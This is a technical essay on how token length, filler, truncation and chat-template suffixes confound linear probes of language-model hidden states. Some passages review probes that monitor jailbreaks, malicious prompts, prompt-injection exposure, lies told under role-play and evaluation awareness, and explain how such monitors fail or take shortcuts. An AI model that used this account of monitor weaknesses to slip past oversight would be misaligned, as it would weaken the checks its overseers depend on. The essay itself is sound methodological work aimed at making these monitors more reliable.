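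Most of these pairs come from common lengths, because a very long sentence seldom has exactly as many tokens as another. The test also can't detect an error that two sentences of equal length share, since a shared error leaves their order unchanged. All three probes make such an error, underestimating the number of propositions by an average of 1.5 to 2.3 in the longest tenth of sentences (48 to 98 tokens).

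### What a straight line leaves behind

Suppose one dimension of the hidden state equals the square of the token count L, and the inputs are 10, 20 or 30 tokens long in equal numbers. The best-fitting straight line is 40L − 333.3.

| Token count | Dimension | Fitted value | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 400 | 466.7 | −66.7 |
| 30 | 900 | 866.7 | 33.3 |

The residual is uncorrelated with length, but its sign separates the 20-token inputs from the others. If every positive input has 20 tokens and the negatives are split evenly between 10 and 30, a linear probe on this residual classifies every input correctly. A logistic regression on token count has an AUROC of only 0.5, because its score can only rise or fall steadily with length. A researcher who used only these two controls would wrongly conclude that length played no part. A decision tree on token count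 would have an AUROC of 1.0, showing that length alone separates the classes.

Real hidden states can encode length along a curve, as Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The regression can fit a curve if it includes further terms, such as L² or log L. In the example, adding L² reduces every residual to zero. Alternatively, inputs can be sorted into length bins and each bin's average hidden state subtracted from the hidden states in that bin. This works for a curve of any shape but needs enough training inputs in every bin. To test whether either correction was flexible enough, a classifier can be trained to predict from the residuals whether an input is short, medium or long. If it succeeds on held-out inputs, the residuals still contain information about length.

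Even if the regression perfectly fits the average at every length, the spread of the values can still depend on length. Suppose a dimension equals L or −L with equal probability, where L is the input length. Its average is zero at every length, so the regression has nothing to subtract, but its square is L². A probe with squared terms can therefore use this dimension to estimate length, although a linear probe can't.

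*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) states that if groups of inputs have the same moments up to order N, no polynomial predictor of degree N can tell the groups apart better than a constant guess under any convex loss. First-order moments are the averages of each dimension, and second-order moments are the averages of products of two dimensions. Equal averages are therefore enough to stop a linear probe, but a quadratic probe may still succeed unless the second-order moments match too.

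### Signal that goes out with length

Regression on length can also remove information that has nothing to do with length. In the earlier test set, 80 of 100 positives and 20 of 100 negatives are long. Suppose a dimension is 1 for every positive input and −1 for every negative one, whatever its length. Because most long inputs are positive and most short ones are negative, the dimension averages 0.6 over long inputs and −0.6 over short ones. Regressing on long versus short subtracts those averages.

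| | Inputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long positives | 80 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Short positives | 20 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Long negatives | 20 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Short negatives | 80 | −1 | −0.4 |

The gap between the class averages shrinks from 2 to 1.28. A threshold at zero still separates the classes in this example, but if the hidden state were noisy, the 160 inputs now closer to zero would be easier to misclassify.

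The shrinkage follows a simple rule. Let r be the correlation between label and length. For a dimension that is related to length only through the label, the regression multiplies the gap between the class averages by:

1 − r²

Here r is 0.6, so the gap shrinks by 36%. The shrinkage should be much smaller in Di Cicco's data. If prompt lengths were normally distributed with the same spread among passed and failed tasks, an AUROC of 0.657 would imply a correlation of about 0.27 and a shrinkage of about 7%. Some of the 0.039 drop could still come from this shrinkage.

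A researcher can avoid the loss by giving the probe the token count L as an extra input. A hidden state and its residual differ only by a linear function of L, so a linear probe that also receives L can produce the same scores from either one. This is conditional probing with token count as the baseline, and the probe's improvement over that baseline measures what the hidden state adds beyond length.

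### When the covariate determines the label

As the correlation between label and covariate approaches 1, the factor 1 − r² approaches zero, and the regression removes every linear difference between the classes. This happened in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, where Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether Qwen3-14B represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently (abduction is inference to the best explanation). They took 250 deductive problems from the LogiQA 2.0 benchmark, 250 inductive ones from ARC-Challenge and 250 abductive ones from αNLI. A linear probe at the last input token identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32.

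The researchers then regressed the hidden states on the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. A probe trained on the residuals had about 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for chance. They concluded that the original separation came entirely from task format.

But the source dataset determines the label, so regressing it out forces a linear probe to perform at about chance, whatever the hidden states contain. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with every covariate. One covariate is 1 for LogiQA problems and 0 for the rest, so the residuals of the LogiQA problems must sum to zero, and the same holds for the other two sources. Because each source is also a class, all three classes have a mean residual of zero, even when the regression also includes option count and response length.

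A linear probe gives a residual r the class scores b + Wr, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. The logistic loss is convex in these scores, which means that its average over a class is at least as large as its value at the class's average score (Jensen's inequality). Since the average residual is zero, for each class c:

average loss in class c ≥ loss(b + W·0, c) = loss(b, c)

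The right-hand side is the loss of a probe with the same constants and all its weights set to zero, and no choice of weights can improve on it. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing linear information from representations, proves this for every convex loss and the converse for the logistic loss. With three equally common classes, the best constants give each class a probability of one third, and the probe is right 33.3% of the time.

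Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, whose penalty leaves small differences between the class averages. The averages also vary a little in held-out data. By this argument, accuracy should be close to the chance level of 33.3% but not exactly equal to it, which is consistent with the reported 33.5%.

If one dimension of the hidden state represented the kind of reasoning perfectly, it would have one value for all LogiQA problems, another for ARC and a third for αNLI, so regressing on source would remove it. Accuracy would then fall to chance, just as it would if the probe had detected only formatting. Both explanations also fit the original 100% accuracy, so neither result shows which explanation is correct. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including source in the regression may remove genuine signal, and they suggest regressing only on option count and response length in future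 work.

In that version, removing option count would also remove any linear contrast between abduction and the average of the other two classes, because only αNLI problems have two options. The model writes its response after the probe's read token, so response length is not part of the input's format, but Merzouk and colleagues found that the hidden state at that token can predict how long the reply will be. If deductive problems need longer arguments, controlling for response length removes a consequence of the reasoning that the probe is supposed to detect.

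The baseline for option count also has an error. Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3% for a logistic regression on option count and take it as a sign that option count partly separates the classes, but 33.3% is chance. A rule that labels two-option problems abductive and four-option problems deductive gets all 250 αNLI and all 250 LogiQA problems right, which is 66.7% of the 750. A coding mistake that gave every problem the same option count would produce the 33.3%. The mistake would not affect the main result, because a problem's source already determines its number of options.

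The researchers also ran two other tests. They compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds, and the closest description matched the intended kind in 42.5% of cases. They also added the difference between two class averages to the hidden states while the model worked on problems it had previously got wrong. This recovered the right answer in 40.0% of cases, compared with 31.7% for random directions. The improvement was not significant, but with at most 15 problems, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Neither test is circular in the way the regression is, but both are too weak to establish that the model reasons in the same way on all three benchmarks.

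### Nonlinear probes after residualization

In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested residualization on ten standard datasets, using the label itself as the covariate. Logistic regression became less accurate, as the derivation above predicts, but several nonlinear classifiers became more accurate. Residualization raised a small decision tree's AUROC on bank customer data from 0.75 to 0.98. A decision tree trained on Sahoo and colleagues' residuals might have scored far above chance for the same reason.

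The increase comes from the subtraction. Suppose a dimension is always 0 or 1, and the fitted slope on token count is 0.001. Ignoring the constant term, the residual is −0.02 or 0.98 for a 20-token input and −0.03 or 0.97 for a 30-token input. The original dimension may have held almost no information about length, but the residual's decimals give the exact token count. A decision tree can place thresholds between such values, while a linear probe has only one weight for the dimension. Storing hidden states in bf16 also rounds them to a coarse set of values, so subtracting a precise fitted value could leave similar traces. Hamdan and colleagues found that skewed features can leak the covariate too, and that the leakage grows with the number of features.

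EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop LEACE, explains the effect in a post on a variant called Oracle LEACE. Replacing features with their least-squares residuals is the smallest change that removes all linear information about the covariate. But the change to each input's features depends on that input's covariate, so it can add information about the covariate. Ordinary LEACE can't do this because it applies the same linear map to every input, regardless of the covariate. EleutherAI recommends ordinary LEACE when a neural network will be trained on the output.

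A higher score after residualization can be a sign of leakage, but removing variation due to the covariate may also make a real signal easier to learn. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions of cognitive test results after removing sex, age and education, and attributes the gain to leakage. To help diagnose leakage, Hamdan and colleagues shuffle each feature across inputs, which destroys its relation to the label, and then residualize and retrain. Any score above chance must then come from the removal step. On the bank data, the decision tree scored 0.48 on shuffled features without residualization and 0.99 with it.

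In a more realistic case, they predicted attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from 6,016 speech features of 126 people. Regressing out a depression score raised the AUROC of a random forest from 0.71 to 0.91, and the forest still reached 0.84 when they shuffled the features before the regression. This shuffling check can miss leakage that depends on how a feature and the covariate vary together, because shuffling destroys that relation. In one of their simulations, leakage showed up only when they shuffled the feature within each value of the covariate. With token count as the covariate, the same check would shuffle each dimension among inputs of the same or nearly the same length.

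## Matching inputs on length by selection or filler

Residualization changes the hidden states, whereas length matching selects inputs or adds filler text to them so that both classes have the same distribution of token counts. If the match is exact, no rule based on length alone can separate the classes, even if the hidden state encodes length along a curve. But selection discards inputs, and filler may affect the probe.

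### Pairs and bins

Suppose five positive inputs have 12, 18, 25, 40 and 90 tokens, and five negative inputs have 11, 19, 24, 60 and 200. Exact pairing matches each positive with an unused negative of the same length and discards the rest, so here it would discard all ten inputs. Pairing within a tolerance also accepts small differences, and a tolerance of one token would keep three pairs. Binning divides the inputs into length ranges and keeps equal numbers of positives and negatives from each range, usually choosing them at random.

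| Method | Positives kept | Negatives kept |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pairing | None | None |
| Tolerance of one token | 12, 18, 25 | 11, 19, 24 |
| Bins ten tokens wide (10–19, 20–29 and so on) | 12, 18, 25 | 11, 19, 24 |
| Bins of 0–29, 30–99 and 100 or more | 12, 18, 25, and either 40 or 90 | 11, 19, 24, 60 |

With a tolerance of one token, the longest remaining input has 25 tokens, so the result applies only to short inputs. The widest bins keep a fourth input in each class but may match a 90-token positive with a 60-token negative.

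A tolerance can also leave a consistent difference in length. If every positive were one token longer than its partner, length would identify the positive in every pair. The researcher should therefore check that the positive's length minus its partner's length averages close to zero across pairs.

### Which tokens to count

The relevant length is the number of tokens up to and including the read token, counted with the model's tokenizer after applying the chat template. A template that adds the same tokens to every input keeps matched inputs matched, but formatting, such as a list of answer options, often adds more tokens to one class.

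Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studies whether probes read at the last token of a model's answer track correctness or the model's own judgement of that answer. As one control, Lu matches on the combined token count of the prompt and response. Matching on the prompt alone would miss differences in response length, which also affect the read token's position.

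Tokenizers split text differently, so inputs matched on length for one model may not be matched for another. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested anomaly scores on five language models and matched inputs by each model's own token counts, so the selected inputs could differ between models.

Matching inputs by character count only roughly matches their token counts. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) compared benchmark questions (median 248 characters) with ordinary user prompts (median 113 characters) and matched them in 30 bins by character count, which left 1,076 prompts per class. The benchmark questions could still have had more tokens, because formulas and numbers often take more tokens per character than common words.

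### How matching changes the sample

Saghir's anomaly scores measure how unusual an input's hidden states are compared with those of normal inputs. The table gives the AUROC of three scores for detecting spam and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). CED-1C reads the final token, while the other two combine hidden states from many tokens.

| Score | Spam, all inputs | Spam, matched | Jailbreaks, all inputs | Jailbreaks, matched |
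|---|---|---|---|---|
| CED-1C | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.626 |
| Input-D²H | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| Input-TV | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |

Input-D²H looked like the best spam detector before length matching but was close to chance afterwards. Input-TV improved a great deal after matching, so a length difference can also hide a useful signal.

Saghir cautions that matching changes the sample as well as the length distribution. For another score, matching kept only 30% of the spam dataset. If long spam messages are easy to recognize by their content, discarding them would lower the AUROC of even a score that ignores length.

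### From 20 examples to 400

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) asked whether a single direction in Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states separates reasoning problems from factual questions. The probe reads the last token of the formatted prompt. Nabi first compared problems from MATH-500 with questions from PopQA, which are much shorter. Length alone separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.994.

Nabi then paired problems and questions of nearly identical token length. This left 20 examples, too few for a reliable test of a probe with 1,024 weights. For the main experiment, Nabi added two datasets, GSM8K for reasoning and TriviaQA for factual recall, and matched the classes by length in ten-token bins. This gave 200 examples of each class.

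| Classifier | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length only, before matching | 0.994 | 96.5% |
| Length only, after matching in bins | 0.66 | 64.8% |
| Word frequencies, after matching in bins | 0.99 | 96.0% |
| Probe at its best layer, after matching in bins | 1.00 | 99.8% |

Nabi credits binning with preserving far more data than strict pairing, but some of the gain may come from a larger pool, since the number of reasoning problems before deduplication also rose from 500 to 7,973. Applying strict pairing to all four datasets would show how much of the gain came from the larger pool.

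### The length signal that bins leave

Binning equalizes the number of inputs of each kind in each length range, but their lengths can still differ within a range. In the bin from 20 to 29 tokens, most reasoning problems could have 28 or 29 tokens while most factual questions have 21 or 22.

There is a limit to how well a simple ranking by length can do after matching. Let p_b be the share of each class that falls in bin b. A random positive and a random negative share a bin with probability Σp_b². If they are in different bins, the positive is longer half the time, because both classes have the same shares. Within a bin, the positive could at most be longer every time. This gives:

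AUROC of length ≤ 0.5 + ½ Σp_b²

The limit is 0.55 with ten equally full bins and 0.67 with three. If Nabi's length classifier simply ranked inputs by length, an AUROC of 0.66 would mean that many inputs fell into a few bins.

A more flexible classifier can exceed this limit. If positives always fell in the upper half of their bin and negatives in the lower half, a decision tree could reach an AUROC of 1.0. A flexible length-only baseline is therefore worth running on the matched data as well as a logistic regression.

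Bins of equal width also allow the largest relative differences in length among short inputs, where the causal mask gives the strongest position signal. Under uniform attention, the last token's weight on the first token falls by 47% as the input grows from 10 to 19 tokens, but by 8% as it grows from 100 to 109. Saghir and Devbunova instead set bin edges by percentile, which makes the bins narrow where many inputs have similar lengths.

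Repeating the analysis with narrower bins shows whether the remaining difference matters. When Saghir increased the number of bins from 5 to 20, the main score's mean AUROC over four tasks stayed between 0.626 and 0.633. A researcher can also evaluate only pairs of exactly equal length, as in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, or residualize the matched hidden states on length, as Di Cicco did with unmatched data.

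### Why the vocabulary still gives the label away

Matching on length leaves differences in wording between the classes. A 30-token mathematics problem still contains mathematical terms, and a 30-token trivia question still asks about people and places. Matching makes P(length | class) the same for both classes, but random selection within each length does not change P(text | length, class).

Nabi's word-frequency classifier, which gives more weight to words that occur in few texts, misclassified about 16 of the 400 inputs, while the probe misclassified about one. Nabi takes this as evidence that the hidden states contain more than word statistics, but the probe may just recognize vocabulary better. The word classifier learned from only 320 texts at a time, while a pretrained model already represents related words similarly. A single direction also reached an AUROC of about 0.99 after the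 first layer, before the model had done much processing.

One of Nabi's directions runs from one class average to the other, so it combines every cue on which the averages differ, which could include length, topic and format. Nabi also argues against such a mixture of cues because one direction did as well as the full probe, but that result doesn't rule it out. The full probe couldn't have done better anyway, because its AUROC was already 1.0. Nabi's conclusion is more cautious than this argument, and is only that the task groups studied are separable, not that there is a universal direction for reasoning.

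Nabi suggests also matching on the word-frequency score, but this would discard most of the examples. If the scores were normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, an AUROC of 0.991 would mean that the two distributions overlapped by about 9%, so matching would keep about 19 of the 200 examples in each class.

The problem extends beyond mathematics and trivia. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for word-frequency classifiers on toxicity and jailbreak data. A length-only baseline near 0.5 would not detect this shortcut.

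A researcher can use a sham deletion to test the effect of particular words without introducing a length difference. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for classifying documents by bibliographic categories, removes the words of each document's own label from one copy and deletes the same number of tokens from another copy as a control. Both copies are equally short, so a larger fall in accuracy on the first copy shows the effect of the label words.

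Prompts matched on length can also still differ in layout between classes. Devbunova trained a last-token probe on the length-matched prompts to distinguish evaluation from ordinary use, then rewrote ordinary prompts as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation. This fell to 7.2% with a new probe trained on data that had both layouts in both classes. But the conversational evaluation prompts added to balance the layouts were shorter than the others, so length may have become a cue again in that part of the data.

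### Filler in one class

Selection works badly when the classes barely overlap in length. Adding neutral text to the shorter inputs instead keeps every input. The model must be able to attend to this filler, because masked padding does not change how much text the model processes.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) used filler to test a proposed sign of deception. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered questions about 20 geographical facts, once honestly and once under role-play instructions to give a false answer. The role-play prompts were longer, so Nyoma put repeated "Note:" tokens before the honest ones until the token counts matched. The AUROC for separating lies from honest answers was 1.000 before and after the filler was added.

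Nyoma's measure is not a single-token probe. It puts the hidden states of all the tokens into a matrix, one row per token, and calculates its residual rank. With σ₁, σ₂ and so on as the matrix's singular values, which measure its size along its main directions in descending order, the formula is:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

A text of eight tokens or fewer always has a residual rank of zero, because its matrix has at most eight nonzero singular values. Longer texts can have more nonzero singular values, so length affects the measure directly through the size of the matrix. A probe that reads one vector does not have this problem, and the replication provides little evidence about how such a probe would respond to length.

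Although the AUROC did not change, the filler raised the average residual rank of honest prompts from 0.160 to 0.179, closing about a quarter of the gap with lies, which averaged 0.238. Repeated tokens may also correct too little for length, because the rows they add to the matrix are probably more alike than those from an equal amount of varied text, such as role-play instructions.

Adding filler to only one class gives a trained probe a new cue. After Nyoma's padding, every honest prompt that needed lengthening contains "Note:" and the lies don't. A length-only baseline would score 0.5, but a classifier based on the presence of "Note:" could be right every time. The last token can attend to the filler, so the hidden state that the probe reads can encode whether filler is present.

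Filler weakens another of Nyoma's length controls. Nyoma trained a linear probe on English lies and tested it in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Neutral filler raised the average length of the honest prompts from 42.8 to 72.9 tokens, matching the lies. AUROC was 1.000 in all four languages. If the filler was similar in every language, a probe that detected only filler could get the same result.

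Padding had a very different effect when Nyoma tested transfer between model families. It reduced the AUROC of a probe trained on Qwen2.5 and tested on Phi-3 from 0.96 to nearly zero, which means the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma found that the filler changed Phi-3's representations unusually strongly, but treats the result as unresolved. The result does show that text with no relevant meaning can have a large effect on a probe.

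### Random filler in both classes

Adding filler of random length to every input, regardless of class, keeps the filler from becoming a cue to the label. This weakens the association between length and label but does not equalize lengths. If negative inputs average 40 tokens and positive ones 60, filler drawn from the same distribution for both classes leaves the expected gap at 20 tokens, but the added variation makes length a less reliable predictor of the label.

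| Filler | Average filler (negative / positive) | Average total length (negative / positive) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 40 / 60 |
| Enough to bring every input to 100 tokens | 60 / 40 | 100 / 100 |
| Random amount from 0 to 200 tokens | 100 / 100 | 140 / 160 |

Filler can't equalize both columns. If L is the length of the content and K the amount of filler, then within each class:

average of (L + K) = average of L + average of K

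When the classes differ in L, making the total lengths equal requires different amounts of filler for each class. If the amount of filler is instead independent of class, the totals still differ by 20 tokens on average, but this difference is small compared with the random variation the filler adds. If the content lengths were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the AUROC of total length would fall from 0.92 to about 0.59. A wider range of filler lengths would bring it closer to 0.5 but make the inputs less like ordinary text.

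Neither approach hides the length of the content. If the model can detect the boundary between filler and content, the hidden state may still reflect the distance from that boundary. Dunefsky and colleagues found that the closing backtick of a string can encode the string's length, so a full stop might encode the length of the sentence after the filler.

### Filler before or after the content

The causal mask prevents filler after the read token from affecting it. Filler between the content and the read token gives the model extra positions to process the content. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer. This raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on systems of equations, and from 54% to about 72% on adding a number to a recalled fact. The researchers also recovered intermediate results from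 the hidden states at the filler tokens.

If a probe predicts whether a model can solve a problem, adding filler after the problem may change whether the model can solve it. If shorter problems receive more filler, the model has more positions in which to work on them. A short fixed suffix would make the read token constant while adding the same amount of text to every input.

Filler placed before the question did not improve accuracy in these experiments, so it is the safer choice. It can still affect the hidden states, as the Phi-3 result suggests, because later tokens attend to it. In a model without a start token, it may also change which token is at position 0, and some attention heads pass that token's identity on to later tokens.

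### Truncation

Cutting every input to the same length needs no filler and keeps every input in the dataset. *SHELF*, for example, compares two collections of prose using only the first 200 words of each document. For a single-token probe, inputs should be cut to a fixed number of tokens, since 200-word passages can differ in token count.

Truncation can delete the evidence for the label. In the example with ten inputs, cutting every input to 11 tokens equalizes the lengths, but the longest input loses 189 of its 200 tokens. If an argument's only error is in its final sentence, the truncated text may contain no error but still be labeled as flawed. A probe could then score badly because the labels no longer fit the texts, even if the hidden states represent errors well.

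Cutting inputs to match their lengths can change the token the probe reads, as it can for inputs over the maximum length. If only the class with longer inputs needs cutting, unfinished endings become a cue to the label. Cutting at the end of a sentence keeps the final punctuation but makes the lengths unequal again. If the inputs use a chat template, truncating the content before applying the template preserves the closing markers.

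## Reading at a fixed suffix

A fixed suffix is a sequence of tokens that ends every input, such as the closing markers of a chat template, an added full stop or a short instruction. If the probe reads the last of these tokens, that token's embedding e adds the same amount, w·e, to every score, so it can't help the probe rank a positive input above a negative one.

A fixed suffix keeps every input in the dataset and works even if the texts end in thousands of different words. But every input the probe scores later must also end with that suffix.

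### Chat-template endings

Many conversational models already have a suitable suffix in the tokens placed between the user's text and the model's reply. *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a paper on predicting from a prompt whether a model will solve a problem, lists these tokens for three model families.

| Model family | Tokens after the user's text |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | End-of-turn marker, line break, start-of-turn marker, the word "assistant", line break |
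| DeepSeek-R1 | Assistant marker, marker that opens the model's reasoning, line break |
| GPT-OSS | End-of-turn marker, start-of-turn marker, the word "assistant" |

The last token is a line break in Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 but the word "assistant" in GPT-OSS, so a description of a probe should name the token it reads as well as its index. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, also adapt the read position to each model's template. Their probes detect whether a software tool's output contains hidden instructions. In the two models where they compared positions, the probes worked best near the start of the assistant's turn and less well after the model had written a tool call.

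*LLMs Encode Their Failures* finds its candidate positions by applying the template to a placeholder prompt and tokenizing whatever follows the placeholder. It counts positions backwards from the last real token, so the same index works for prompts of any length. It trains a probe for each combination of layer and position. The study reports that its probes are sensitive to the choice of position, even though each candidate position holds the same token in every prompt.

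### The cost of trying many positions

Trying many positions inflates the best score if the researcher uses the same inputs to choose the best probe and to report its score. In a 28-layer model with Qwen2.5's five-token ending, there are 140 combinations of layer and position. If none of the probes had learned anything and the test set had 100 positive and 100 negative inputs, each AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the scores were also independent, the highest would average about 0.61. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is smaller, but it grows as the test set shrinks.

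Using only the training data to make the choice avoids this. According to its appendix, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* sets aside 20% of the training set for choosing the layer, the position and one of eight regularization strengths, then evaluates the chosen probe once on the test set. Its main text instead describes five-fold cross-validation, which would also keep the test set out of the choice. *Legible Failures* (2026), a study of how models mix up facts within a prompt, divides 600 trials into three equal parts, one for training probes, one for choosing the layer and one for reporting results.

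Dong and colleagues instead chose the layer for their main results by its AUROC on the held-out data, a choice they call descriptive. Their scores of 0.934 to 0.979 are therefore the highest from many layers on that same data. For one model, the held-out data contain 22,691 points, so choosing the highest score may have raised the result only slightly by chance, but those points come from only 16 experimental settings.

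Choosing a layer using only the training data can still go wrong if related inputs end up on both sides of the split. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical inputs with opposite labels. With a random split, many test inputs had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label. A probe at layer 8 was then right only 24.4% of the time, and the split would have been useless for choosing a layer. Keeping each pair together raised the accuracy to 56%, and the best layer reached about 88%.

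### The constant-embedding check

When the read token is the same for every input, layer 0 provides a simple test of the extraction code. If the model adds no absolute position vector, the read token's hidden state at layer 0, before any attention, is the same embedding e for every input. A linear probe then gives every input the same score, w·e + b, so every positive ties with every negative. AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, and accuracy can't exceed the share of the larger class in the test set.

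When the read token is supposed to be the same in every input, a layer-0 score above chance indicates an extraction error, although it can reflect a real link between tokens and labels in the data when the token varies. The code may have read different tokens in different inputs or taken the hidden states from a later layer. Comparing the layer-0 vectors directly is simpler than training a probe, because they should be identical when the token is constant.

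An AUROC below 0.5 can have a harmless cause. In cross-validation, a fold with more positives in its test set has fewer in its training set, which lowers the constant b. Pooling the probe's scores from all folds therefore ranks positives slightly too low. Computing AUROC separately for each fold gives exactly 0.5.

In models with learned absolute position embeddings, the layer-0 hidden state also varies with input length, so the check should use the embedding table or compare token IDs.

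*MIRAGE* (2026) shows how matching the read token changes a probe's results. Its probe separated 20 malicious from 20 benign prompts in Qwen-7B, apparently even at the embedding layer, where it could only use the last token's identity. When the researchers matched the last token across the two classes, AUROC fell to chance at the embedding layer, but the later layers still separated the prompts. With randomly shuffled labels, AUROC was 0.487 at the embedding layer and averaged 0.51 in later layers, so the procedure wasn't creating the signal. Matching rules out the last token's identity as the explanation for the later layers' results, but the prompts could still differ in their other words and in length.

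Code can pass the layer-0 check and still read the wrong token. For example, if it reads one position too early in a template, it gets a different token that is also constant.

### Merges at the join and template mistakes

A tokenizer can merge the first characters of a fixed suffix with the end of the text, so the suffix is not always tokenized the same way. If the suffix is a single full stop, for example, a statement ending in a closing bracket may end in one token that combines the bracket and the full stop, while other statements end in a full stop alone. The layer-0 check detects this error because the read token varies.

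A longer suffix keeps the merge away from the read token, but the text's ending can still affect how the start of the suffix is tokenized. Some tokenizers have a single token for a question mark followed by a line break. If the suffix starts with a line break, that line break may merge with a question mark at the end of one text but remain a separate token after a text that ends differently. The layer-0 check passes because the last token is still constant, but its activations in later layers can reflect the difference.

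To prevent such merges, the researcher can tokenize the text and the suffix separately, then join the two lists of token IDs. Automatic start tokens should be off for the suffix, or an extra one may appear in the middle of the input. Starting the suffix with a special marker also works, because tokenizers normally keep special markers separate from ordinary text. For a suffix of k tokens, the last k token IDs should be identical in every input.

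Some template mistakes affect every input in the same way, such as the duplicate start token in Attention Tracker's code. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.534, close to chance, when the inputs had the same mistake. Fixing it changed both the AUROC and the selected layer. The paper does not interpret the new score because it did not estimate how much scores would vary by chance for this model. The layer-0 check can't detect a duplicate start token because the probe reads a different token. Printing the complete token sequence for a few inputs reveals the duplicate.

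Templates can also introduce differences between classes. Some insert the current date, which becomes a cue if the researcher extracts the positives on one day and the negatives on another. Others include the opening of the assistant's turn only if the code requests it, so using different settings for the two classes would make the probe read a different token in each.

### What a constant token still carries

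After the embedding layer, attention brings information from the rest of the input into the hidden state of the token being probed. This includes length, since a delimiter can encode how long the preceding text is. Length baselines and regressions such as Di Cicco's are therefore still useful with a fixed suffix.

The last words of the text can also strongly affect the hidden state at the read token. David and colleagues tested how typing errors affect a probe for malicious prompts. They measured how far small edits rotate the hidden state at the marker that closes the user's turn. The table gives their results for a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

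| Change to the prompt | Tokens from the edit to the marker | Rotation at the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error in a word | 10 | 4.7° |
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° |
| Question mark replaced by a full stop | 1 | 7.9° |
| Question mark replaced by a slash | 1 | 26.4° |
| Entirely different prompt | | 34.6° |

Replacing the question mark with a full stop has almost a quarter of the effect of changing the whole prompt. If positive inputs tend to end in question marks and negative ones in full stops, a probe at the marker may use that difference, even though it never reads the punctuation directly.

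The effect of an edit fades quickly with distance. At the mistyped word, the rotation averaged 43° to 56° across three models. In Llama, it was below 15% of its original size about ten tokens later and kept falling slowly after that.

Words elsewhere in the prompt matter too. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* compares its template-position probes with models that use only word frequencies or the number of words. On competition mathematics problems, the probes' predictions of human difficulty have a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the human ratings. Predictions from word frequencies alone reach 0.72 to 0.74, and those from the number of words reach 0.15.

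The number of words is a much stronger predictor in another of the study's tests, where the task is to predict whether Qwen2.5-1.5B will solve a mathematics problem when it always picks the most likely next token. Averaged over three datasets, the number of words has an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe, even though the probe always reads the same token.

### A suffix on a temporary copy of the cache

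David and colleagues use the decay with distance to make their probe less sensitive to typing errors. They add a neutral suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message and read the hidden state at the end of the suffix.

To keep the suffix from affecting the model's reply, they run it on a temporary branch of the key-value cache, which stores the attention keys and values of tokens the model has already processed. They read the hidden state and discard the branch, and the model writes its reply from the original cache. For Llama-3.1-8B, the suffix takes 3.75 MB of memory per request and adds less than 4 milliseconds when the model handles one request at a time.

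The table shows the share of malicious prompts that each probe detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of benign ones.

| Probe | Clean prompts | Prompts with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| No suffix, trained on typing errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Neutral suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The suffix nearly eliminated the loss from typing errors, but only on prompts from the same datasets as the training data. David and colleagues also left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. On the seven datasets with both malicious and benign prompts, the suffix raised average detection on prompts without typing errors from 38.9% to 47.2%. Typing errors reduced detection by 4.5 percentage points with the suffix and by 3.5 without it.

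Rotation depends on more than distance. Placing the suffix in a separate system message left about half as much rotation as adding it to the user's message at the same distance.

David and colleagues describe the hidden state at the end of the suffix as dominated by the suffix itself. Their probe standardizes each dimension, which subtracts the constant part of the hidden state and rescales the part that varies, so this dominance does not make the user's message hard to read. The 99.3% detection rate shows that the hidden state still contains much information about the message, possibly including the surface features that differ between the classes.

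### Asking the model about the text

A suffix can also ask the model about the property the probe is meant to detect. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, call this "prompted probing". Their suffix asks, for example, whether the preceding passage contains violence and tells the model to answer "Yes" or "No". They train a linear probe on the last token's hidden state, before the model answers. The idea builds on a 2023 method by Zou and colleagues, which also prompts the model about a concept but finds a direction for that concept without labels.

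Tillman and Mossing, of OpenAI, tested the method on a version of GPT-4o. They probed for harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages, for wrong answers to factual questions, and for the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes did better than ordinary last-token probes, especially with few training examples. They also tested how well the probes transferred from English to other languages and between conversations and other texts. Among probes that performed equally well on familiar data, prompted probes did at least as well as ordinary ones on new data.

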